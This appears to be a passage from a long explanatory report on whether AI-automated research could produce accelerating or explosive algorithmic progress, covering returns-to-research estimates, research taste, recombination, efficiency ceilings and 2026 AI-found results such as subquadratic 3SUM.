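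Those studies used models from 2024, and the obvious remedy is to let a model learn from experimental results. Si and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Their system turned ideas into code, ran the code on GPUs and used the best results to prompt the next round. Within ten rounds it cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But with most models, the ideas stopped improving early. Using reinforcement learning to reward ideas that worked improved the average idea but not the best ones, because the model settled on a few simple changes. Rewarding reliable success can therefore reduce the variety a search needs to find exceptional ideas.

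### Whether researchers build on what AI finds

In Weitzman's account, a discovery is valuable partly because it can be combined with others to produce new ones. Software vulnerabilities are the clearest case of AI speeding up discovery, but once a developer fixes a flaw, there is usually little left to build on, although the technique that found it may work elsewhere. A boom in such discoveries therefore looks more like finding existing flaws one by one than like recombinant growth.

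In mathematics, researchers have built on methods that AI systems found. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 5 × 5 matrices with 96 multiplications, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had transformed that scheme, step by step, into one that needed only 95. Other mathematicians later converted AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices into one that doesn't need complex numbers.

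A result from October 2026 may open up more possibilities. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions, one about how hard it is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other about how hard it is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The gains in speed are tiny. The running time for the first problem used to grow roughly as the square of the list's length, and the exponent is now 1.9992 instead of 2.

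Computer scientists had used these assumptions for years to argue that many other problems had no substantially faster solution. Those arguments no longer hold as they stood, so researchers have reason to revisit those problems. Researchers had also shown that a faster method for shortest routes would give faster methods for several related problems. They can now combine those older results with the AI discovery, which is a full example of recombination.

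There is less evidence of this in machine learning. So far, the autoresearch method seems to have spread more than the 20 changes. Willison describes a developer who used a variant of the method to have Claude run 90 experiments on making a large language model run efficiently from flash storage. The experiments drew on a published paper about flash memory, and the resulting code was specific to that task.

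Researchers could test this properly with the nanoGPT speedrun, because its code and history are public. They could take each record that credits AI, remove its change from the current program, and see which later improvements stop working or become less useful, then repeat this for human records of similar size from the same months. If later improvements depended on the AI changes as often as on the human ones, that would be good evidence that AI discoveries enlarge the adjacent possible in machine learning. Muon led to two substantial improvements within two weeks, so researchers might not have to wait long for results.

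## Whether more capable AI raises the returns to research

In a software feedback loop, the number of AI researchers grows with algorithmic efficiency, but each doubling of efficiency probably takes more work than the last. Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought compares these effects in a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. At first there is one AI, which writes a paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months, and the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months for it, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same.

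### Doubling times above and below r = 1

Each doubling of cumulative research brings r doublings of efficiency. Cumulative research therefore rises in proportion to A^(1/r), and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work. If they lose nothing by working in parallel (λ = 1), each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This is exactly 1 when r is 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

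| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling takes | A is about 1,000 times as high after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 months | 4.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 11 hours | 2.7 months |

If λ is below 1, the ratio becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which is closer to 1 whether r is above or below 1. When λ is 0.5, the ratio is 1.09 for r = 0.8 and 0.94 for r = 1.2.

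Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress, including gains from new chips. The starting speed depends on c and R, and r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

For r above 1, the formula eventually gives infinite efficiency, which is absurd. At r = 1.2, this happens after about nine months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this requires the generation time, the time for one pass through the feedback loop, to shrink towards zero. If researchers can't build a new generation in less than, say, three months, efficiency stays finite, but growth could still be faster than exponential. If four successive three-month generations brought one, two, four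 and eight doublings, A would be about 33,000 times as high after a year.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson took most of their estimates from Epoch AI's research on how fast algorithms improve as more people work on them. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others were:

- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming
- 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs
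- 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once

Only image recognition and reinforcement learning are close to current AI methods, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data, not compute. Eth and Davidson also made a very rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, based on typical algorithms for large problems improving by 28% a year while programming jobs and computing degrees in the United States grew by about 7%.

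Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates upwards twice. Anthropic had informally estimated that better post-training was worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, close to the 2.8-fold gain from better training algorithms. These gains multiply, so counting both roughly doubles the growth rate of A and could double r. The second adjustment counted new abilities as well as old ones achieved with less compute, which Eth and Davidson thought might double r again. Together, the adjustments would raise the image recognition figure to 5.6, but Eth and Davidson settled on a best guess of 1 to 4.

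The post-training adjustment is probably too generous, because it assumes that research input grew no faster in post-training than in the rest of the field. Hardly anyone worked on post-training language models in 2019, so the input very likely grew faster, and some of the progress came from that growth.

Most later central estimates are closer to 1. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) compares several in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, including one that Davidson and Thomas Houlden made in 2025.

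| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Compute needed to run and train models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of A and of research inputs | 1 | – |

The last two show how much r depends on the choice of data. Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly staff growth (about 2.4-fold). Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. Combining Tadepalli's efficiency figure with their input figure would give an r of 0.84.

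All these estimates come from years when experiment compute was growing, so r could be much lower with hardware fixed.

### How better researchers differ from more researchers

The usual equation treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise calls growth driven only by efficiency a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

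An AI system can improve as a researcher in several ways, and they have very different effects on

growth of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β).

Running more AI researchers raises R but does not change λ or β, so r stays the same. If the number of researchers rises tenfold and λ is 0.5, progress becomes about 3.2 times as fast. The software feedback loop already includes the extra researchers that better algorithms make it possible to run.

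A one-time improvement in judgement raises c. Suppose a new model chooses experiments so well that research goes twice as fast at every level of A. If λ is 1 and r is 0.8, each doubling of A still takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so after four doublings, doubling A takes as long as it did just before the new model arrived. The company stays ahead of where it would have been without the model, but its progress keeps slowing.

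Judgement could instead keep improving as A rises. Suppose each doubling of A makes it 2^q times as good, so that c becomes c·A^q. Then

growth of A = c·A^q·R^λ·A^(−β) = c·R^λ·A^(−(β − q)),

and r rises from λ/β to

λ/(β − q).

With λ at 1 and β at 1.25, r is 0.8, and each doubling of A takes 19% longer than the one before. If q is 0.3, which means judgement improves by about 23% with each doubling of A, r rises to 1.05 and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. The break-even point is a 19% improvement in judgement per doubling, which exactly cancels the slowdown.

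Progress keeps speeding up only if judgement keeps improving by more than 19% with each doubling of A. If each doubling instead added half of the original level of judgement, judgement would go from 1 to 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Progress would speed up over the first four doublings and then slow down, because the fifth would improve judgement by only about 17%. A company could easily mistake the early speed-up for a lasting one.

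Researchers could estimate q by training models with the same compute but algorithms from different years, then giving each model the same number of experiments to improve the same program. This would measure whether better algorithms produce models that are better at research, and whether the percentage gain has declined.

### Why reach needs more than one number

A system may also become able to make discoveries that it could not have made before, however long it tried. No single value of r can describe this greater reach, h. In the apple-picking model, r would look high when a new generation of AI appeared, then fall towards zero as that generation used up the improvements within its reach.

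Tadepalli captures part of this with two measures of returns. Efficiency returns concern how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability returns concern the share of research tasks it can do. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to exceed 1. If efficiency returns alone exceed 1, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If capability returns alone do, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks and eventually runs short of it.

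Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the second measure from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46% of that growth comes from better software, and the rest from more compute.
2. The lengths of METR's 96 tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.
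3. Research tasks can only partly substitute for one another, so shrinking the human share greatly raises the amount of research that is possible.

This gives capability returns of 3.45 and efficiency returns of 1.07. Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80%. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

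The capability figure is less certain than it looks. METR measured how long its tasks take to complete, but choosing a research direction may be a different kind of work from a long software task. Capability returns would be only about 0.5 if each doubling automated the lowest share of work that Tadepalli considers and tasks could not substitute for one another. The model also assumes that each doubling automates the same fraction of the remaining work, which rules out a point where AI stops automating more work.

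### Which effect recombination would need

In Weitzman's model, once money limits testing, the number of untried combinations no longer affects how many ideas researchers find, and the returns to research, r, equal 1 when measured by the number of ideas. A larger supply of combinations is therefore not enough to make AI progress accelerate, although some people expect it to accelerate because each new discovery gives AI more ideas to combine.

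An AI that was better at picking out good combinations would raise c, perhaps by a lot. To raise r, it would have to keep getting better at this as ideas accumulated, even though the number of combinations would grow far faster than the number of ideas.

Recombination could also help by repeatedly bringing new discoveries within an AI's reach. That would renew the supply of easy improvements even if the AI's judgement got no better, but there would have to be enough of these improvements, and the AI would still have to test them.

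Raising r to account for recombination can also count the same benefit twice. β is a net figure, so historical estimates of r already include the help researchers got from combining earlier discoveries. Anyone who raises an estimate of 1.2 because ideas recombine has to explain why AI would gain more from recombination than people did.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Research taste, the ability to choose and learn from experiments, is central to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The model treats it as a separate skill from writing code. In its forecast, AI first takes over coding and later develops superhuman research taste, which speeds up the development of its successors.

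The model uses the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With training compute fixed, this number corresponds to q. Taste can drive an acceleration by itself if q exceeds β. This is a much higher threshold than in the previous example, where extra copies also contributed and q only had to exceed β − λ. With λ at 1 and β at 1.25, taste alone would have to become about 2.4 times as good with each doubling of A, compared with 1.19 times when more copies help fully.

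With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the developers, taste alone is enough in 38% of simulations. Many of the others still reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly every mental task. The median simulation takes five years to go from fully automated coding to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate, which also accounts for factors outside the model, is two years.

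The model averages taste over everyone in a laboratory, a weakness its developers acknowledge. A few excellent researchers may matter more than an average suggests because they set the direction for everyone else. The model also leaves out ways that human and AI taste might complement each other.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not distinguish taste from engineering, so it forecasts when automation will arrive but not how fast AI will improve afterwards. It criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on the time horizon. In that model, changing the one parameter that determines whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially can move the forecast date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

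### A rough measure of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration covers every way in which AI helps research, including better judgement and faster coding, without modelling taste directly. The condition is that the strength of the loop exceeds 1. They calculate this strength by multiplying r by the rise in research effort per unit of capability and by the rise in capability per unit of A.

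They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's AECI is based. Doubling A adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, research effort must double over those 4.5 points to sustain the pace, which is a rise of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

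There is almost no direct evidence on this. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even if the staff weren't overestimating.

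The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. All four rows accept the fourfold figure.

| Assumption | Research gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Research speeds up as much as researchers do | 9% | 0.56 |
| Half of research effort is compute, which stays fixed | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| Two thirds is compute, which stays fixed | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| As in the first row, but A rises tenfold a year, so r is 2.1 | 9% | 1.18 |

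The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on disputed figures for algorithmic progress and the role of compute. In its summary of the work, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says a substantial acceleration cannot be ruled out.

An average over 16 points may also understate the current return, since Cunningham and colleagues think the research benefit of each new point has been rising. If Anthropic staff were also right that newer internal models brought a twelvefold speedup, and those models were less than seven points ahead of the ones that brought a fourfold speedup, the gain per point would be above 15%, before adjusting for compute. But staff guesses are weak evidence, especially when they come from surveys that ask different questions.

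Even a loop that can't sustain itself speeds up progress while companies keep adding chips and staff. A loop of strength L, where L is below 1, multiplies the long-run growth rate of A by 1/(1 − L), because each improvement leads to L further improvements, those lead to L² more, and so on. If L is 0.5, the growth rate doubles. If companies then stopped adding chips and staff, growth would gradually slow.

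Cunningham and colleagues also expect that acceleration may come in spurts. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute that process needs, training would become only twice as efficient. Acceleration could also be narrow, since AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where it can check its results, without becoming much better at most other work.

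### Naam's case that the loop is much too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that OpenAI's data also point to a weak loop. He adds that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that the gains from impressive-looking AI results diminish sharply, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the current pace.

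A loop five to ten times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. This is much lower than the 0.56 in the table's first row, but the third row gives 0.19, so the two estimates are compatible if compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. Naam's range would also follow if staff greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

If the feedback loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, as Naam thinks, it would raise long-run growth by only 11–25%. Progress at Anthropic recently became roughly twice as fast. If METR is right that AI caused most of that acceleration, either the loop is stronger than Naam thinks or the gains are a temporary jump.

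Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic and notes that the case rests on many assumptions. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data are needed. The estimate describes the loop as it is now, so it would be a poor guide to the future if AI keeps contributing more to research with each generation.

### Feedback between fields

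The discussion so far has considered only AI that improves its own software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models how progress in one field helps research in others. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would then speed up software research. In the model, progress also raises economic output, which pays for more research.

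Such links can offset diminishing returns. Suppose that doubling software efficiency multiplies the amount of software progress per year by 2^0.8. That is less than double, so software can't sustain an acceleration by itself. Suppose the same is true of hardware, and that a doubling in either field also multiplies yearly progress in the other by 2^0.3. When both fields double, yearly progress in each rises by a factor of 2^1.1, or about 2.14. Because this is more than double, the percentage growth rate rises in both.

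For many fields, these exponents can go in a table, with a row for each field whose progress speeds up and a column for each field that helps it. Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth is that the table's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network amplifies progress when its fields advance together in the right proportions. In this example, it is 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1.

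In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Part of the acceleration in this simulation comes from better hardware and greater investment, so it doesn't show that r exceeds 1 with hardware fixed. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the software loop because they take time to produce more chips. The simulation also assumes that companies can fully automate software research, while Tadepalli's model is about how quickly they can approach that point. The simulation mainly shows that explosive growth is possible even with a weak software loop, if progress elsewhere helps it enough.

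*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that if AI companies share improvements, the industry can accelerate even when no company could do so alone. Keeping a new training method secret could therefore slow the industry's progress, even if it helps the company that discovered the method stay ahead.

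## Ceilings on algorithmic efficiency

If r stays above 1, the equations for a software feedback loop eventually give infinite efficiency. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* calls this implausible and argues that real progress will reach effective limits. If the ceiling on software efficiency is close, even a strong feedback loop will soon have no further gains to make.

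### The least work a task can take

We can calculate a lower limit on the number of comparisons needed to sort a list. Ten names can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders. Comparing two names has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it leaves at least half of the remaining orders open, and no method can guarantee the right order with fewer than 22 comparisons. For 1,000 names, the limit is about 8,530. Comparing every name with every other takes 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, takes at most 8,977, so no later discovery could reduce that worst case by more than about 5%.

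Training a language model must also take some minimum amount of computation, but nobody has proved a useful lower bound. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and today's method uses 8 × 10^20 operations to train it. Writing each parameter once takes a billion operations, so A can't rise more than 800 billion-fold for a model of this size. The true limit is presumably far lower, because this count doesn't include any operations for processing data.

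Algorithms also need a minimum amount of data. If a test asks for the birthdays of a million people, an algorithm can't work them out by reasoning, so each birthday has to be somewhere in the training text.

### Loss that no model can remove

Suppose it rains on half of all days, at random. A forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, the lowest possible without further information. Always giving 0.8 raises the loss to 0.92. Text is also partly random, so even a perfect model would have some loss, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at 1.9 for the text they used. On their curve for the Transformer, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the gap between a model's loss and 1.9, and halving the gap takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

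This floor limits the benefit of a higher A rather than limiting A directly. It doesn't determine how much compute a model needs to reach a loss of 3.0, but it does limit how far the loss can fall. If a model's loss is already 2.0, a tenfold rise in A lowers it by only about 0.02. Even that might matter, because small differences in loss can go with large differences in what a model can do.

### When more combinations stop helping

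In Jones's model, combinations can sustain growth only if there is no upper limit to how good an idea can be. Suppose instead that quality runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the ceiling, and that every value is equally likely. K random draws divide the line from 0 to 1 into K + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length. The expected gap between the best draw and the ceiling is therefore 1/(K + 1), and

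expected best of K draws = K/(K + 1).

Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and the best of them has an expected quality of 0.999. Another ten ingredients raise the number of recipes to about a million but the best quality by only 0.1%. Recombination gets a field to the ceiling sooner but doesn't raise the ceiling. If quality represents efficiency and each recipe must be tested, r falls sharply as the field approaches the ceiling. Doubling the number of tests from 100 to 200 raises the expected best quality by 0.5%, or about 0.007 doublings.

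The result depends heavily on what "quality" means, though. If it is the share of computation that an idea saves, it still can't exceed 1, but the best of K ideas typically leaves about 1/K of the original computation. A is then roughly K and grows without limit as K increases. An upper bound on savings caps A only if the bound is below 100%. If 1% of the computation is unavoidable, A can't exceed 100. The argument from bounded ideas therefore depends on the argument from minimum computation.

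### How far away the ceiling might be

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 forecast puts the ceiling on algorithmic efficiency 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (a million to ten quadrillion times) above the efficiency of the first AI that can do all AI research.

Estimates of the ceiling rest partly on a comparison with human learning. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person reaches expert level on roughly 10^24 operations. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, then human learning is 10,000 times as efficient, and at least that much improvement must be possible.

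With those figures, the other 2 to 12 orders of magnitude have to come from going beyond the brain. This seems possible, because a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and nobody can give a child the best possible training data for 30 years. But the size of the gains is mostly guesswork. Davidson interviewed various people about them and had others review the results. He calls the estimates especially speculative and accepts that the range should be much wider, which would make both very large and very small explosions more likely.

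The comparison with the brain is shaky too. Estimates of the brain's speed differ by several orders of magnitude. The figure of 10^24 also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the human brain. If a newborn's brain already contains much of what an AI has to learn from data, human learning is less efficient than it looks.

The table converts the distance into years at three constant rates. The two slower rates are estimates of recent progress in training, and the third is the rate if AI researchers double the exponent.

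| Growth of A | 6 orders of magnitude | 10 orders | 16 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 15 years | 25 years | 40 years |
| 10-fold a year | 6 years | 10 years | 16 years |
| 100-fold a year | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |

If the feedback loop is explosive, the distance to the ceiling has little effect on how soon efficiency reaches it. Suppose r stays at 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month. Efficiency then rises by 6 orders of magnitude in 8.3 months and by 16 orders in 9.2 months, so a ceiling ten billion times higher is reached less than a month later.

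### How a ceiling bends the path

r would probably fall before efficiency reached the ceiling, because the remaining improvements would be smaller and harder to find. Suppose the ceiling is 20 doublings away, or about a million-fold, which is the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. Suppose also that r starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling. If λ is 1 and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, each doubling again takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

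| Doubling | r when it starts | Time it takes | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 | 1 month | 1 month |
| 5th | 1.6 | 9 days | 3 months |
| 10th | 1.1 | 4 days | 3.9 months |
| 15th | 0.6 | 12 days | 5 months |
| 17th | 0.4 | 2.2 months | 8 months |
| 18th | 0.3 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 19th | 0.2 | 15 years | 16 years |

If r had stayed at 2, efficiency would have become infinite after 3.4 months. With the ceiling, the number of doublings follows an S-curve over time. Progress is fastest around the tenth doubling, when A is only a thousandth of its maximum, and has nearly stopped by the eighteenth.

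The steady fall in r is an assumption. If r stayed high until the last few doublings, progress would be faster and stop more abruptly. Either way, the early months would look much like an explosion without a ceiling, so a company couldn't tell from its own acceleration how far progress would go. Even a ceiling this low would allow about a 33,000-fold gain in five months.

### A barrier that rested on failed attempts

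In October 2026, Claude refuted the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, two limits on algorithmic efficiency that computer scientists had long believed in. The textbook method for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero, takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, or a trillion steps for a million numbers. The textbook method for all-pairs shortest paths takes about n³ steps for a network of n points. According to the hypotheses, no algorithm could lower either exponent.

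Nobody had proved this. The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier that accepts both hypotheses. Its main evidence is that many people had tried and failed to beat the textbook methods.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) explains how Claude's algorithm works. The algorithm depends on a way to calculate selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Earlier methods calculated either the entries one at a time or the whole product, and both took too long. Claude took Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for calculating the whole product and left out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind, to argue that calculating selected entries was hard.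 With Claude's method, the same conversions made 3SUM and shortest paths faster to solve.

This is a recombination of fairly old ingredients. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix methods, without success. Until October 2026, anyone looking at the record of failures would have concluded that 3SUM had reached its ceiling, even though a suitable ingredient had been available for more than 40 years.

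Mathematicians had proved some lower limits on the number of steps needed. These still hold, but each applies only to methods that use the kinds of step its proof allows. For instance, any method that finds shortest paths purely by comparing the lengths of paths needs about n³ steps. The new algorithm avoids this limit by converting the lengths into another form and then counting triangles in a network. Filing names by their letters similarly avoids the limit on sorting by comparison, because it doesn't compare the names with each other.

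### How much a broken barrier is worth

The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. Later in October, *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (Majdoddin, 2026) lowered them to 1.9945 and 2.9945. On 11 October, Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, listed a computer-checked 3SUM algorithm with an exponent of 1.962. The table shows what these exponents would save if nothing else about the running time changed.

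| Problem | Exponent | Steps saved when n is a million | Size at which the steps halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 1.9992 | 1.1% | 10^376 |
| 3SUM | 1.9945 | 7.3% | 10^55 |
| 3SUM | 1.962 | 41% | about 80 million |
| Shortest paths | 2.9995 | 0.7% | 10^602 |
| Shortest paths | 2.9945 | 7.3% | 10^55 |

The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms, so no real input would be large enough for the original result to halve the computation. Even the later figures overstate the savings, because an exponent leaves out constant factors. A method whose constant factor is a hundred times larger is slower at any realistic input size.

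Other bounds broken in 2026 gave similarly small gains. The best method for multiplying two n-digit numbers took about n log n steps. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that this bound was "widely believed to be optimal". OpenAI's first improvement lowered the exponent of the logarithm from 1 by about 1.6 × 10^−55. By 12 October others had increased that reduction to about 0.0015, which would still save less than 1% of the steps on numbers with 2^64 digits.

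The exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it, and OpenAI announced its own algorithm the same week. Relying on ChatGPT's reading of the paper, Recht reports in *Galactus the Devourer* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless there are more than 10^(10^25) variables.

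A broken barrier can matter more for what researchers try next than for the speedup itself. Within weeks of the first result, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain, and extended it to sums of any larger odd number of terms. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, considers it important for the field to work out which of the problems tied to the two hypotheses are really hard. In the apple-picking model, the first apple was tiny, but people learned from it that a part of the tree they had thought was bare has fruit.

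### A ceiling that turned out to be real

The history of matrix multiplication, the main operation in training a neural network, shows how badly a slowdown can mislead people about where the limit is. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the later records, in which the exponent fell from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371177 in August 2026. After a drop of only about 0.005 in 36 years, it would have been natural to guess that the limit was about 2.37.

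In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25, and on 24 November it proved that no method can go lower. Aaronson (2026) describes the result in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2, which was too low.

This ceiling also depends on scale. Ignoring fixed overhead, a method with an exponent of 2.25 is about 1,000 times as fast as the textbook one when n is 10,000, and about 32,000 times as fast when n is a million. But the overhead is large enough that AI chips mostly use the textbook method, so for AI training the proved limit matters less than the best method that suits the chips.

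### Whether new tasks and data offer an escape

The usual reply is that a ceiling applies to one task and one method, while researchers keep finding new tasks, sources of data and kinds of system. Merge sort, invented in 1945, is nearly as good as sorting by comparison can get, but computing has kept improving since then.

Sometimes new information lowers the floor on loss. In the rain example, a forecaster who gets satellite pictures might be able to say each day, correctly, that the chance of rain is either 90% or 10%. The lowest possible loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.33, because the old floor came from missing information rather than from the weather itself. The forecaster is still predicting the same thing, rain or no rain, and users get a better forecast.

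In other cases only the measure has changed. If a company can't make its text model any more efficient and builds a video model, it has a valuable new product, but A for text hasn't changed. To tell whether efficiency has improved, one can hold the desired result constant, count all the resources that go into it, including the compute behind any larger model used in training, and check whether the total still falls.

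In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson distinguish efficiency improvements, where a new system does about the same as an old one with less compute, from capability improvements, where it does something better or for the first time. They admit the line is fuzzy, since a company can usually turn cheaper training into a larger and more capable model. A ceiling on algorithmic efficiency would end capability gains that come from cheaper training, but it wouldn't rule out new capabilities from other sources.

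A software feedback loop depends on how efficiently AI systems can do research. Researchers could measure this by choosing a set of solved machine learning problems, keeping the solutions out of the training data, and recording how much compute successive AI systems need to solve them, including a share of the compute used in training. If the compute needed kept falling after progress on text prediction had levelled off, new kinds of system would be allowing the loop to continue past the limit on text prediction.

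Even then, solving that fixed set of problems would take some minimum number of operations, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can do only so many operations a year. The feedback loop would keep accelerating only if the answers to new research questions let the same chips do still more research. New questions would keep appearing, and some answers might be worth far more than earlier ones, but that doesn't guarantee they would have this effect.
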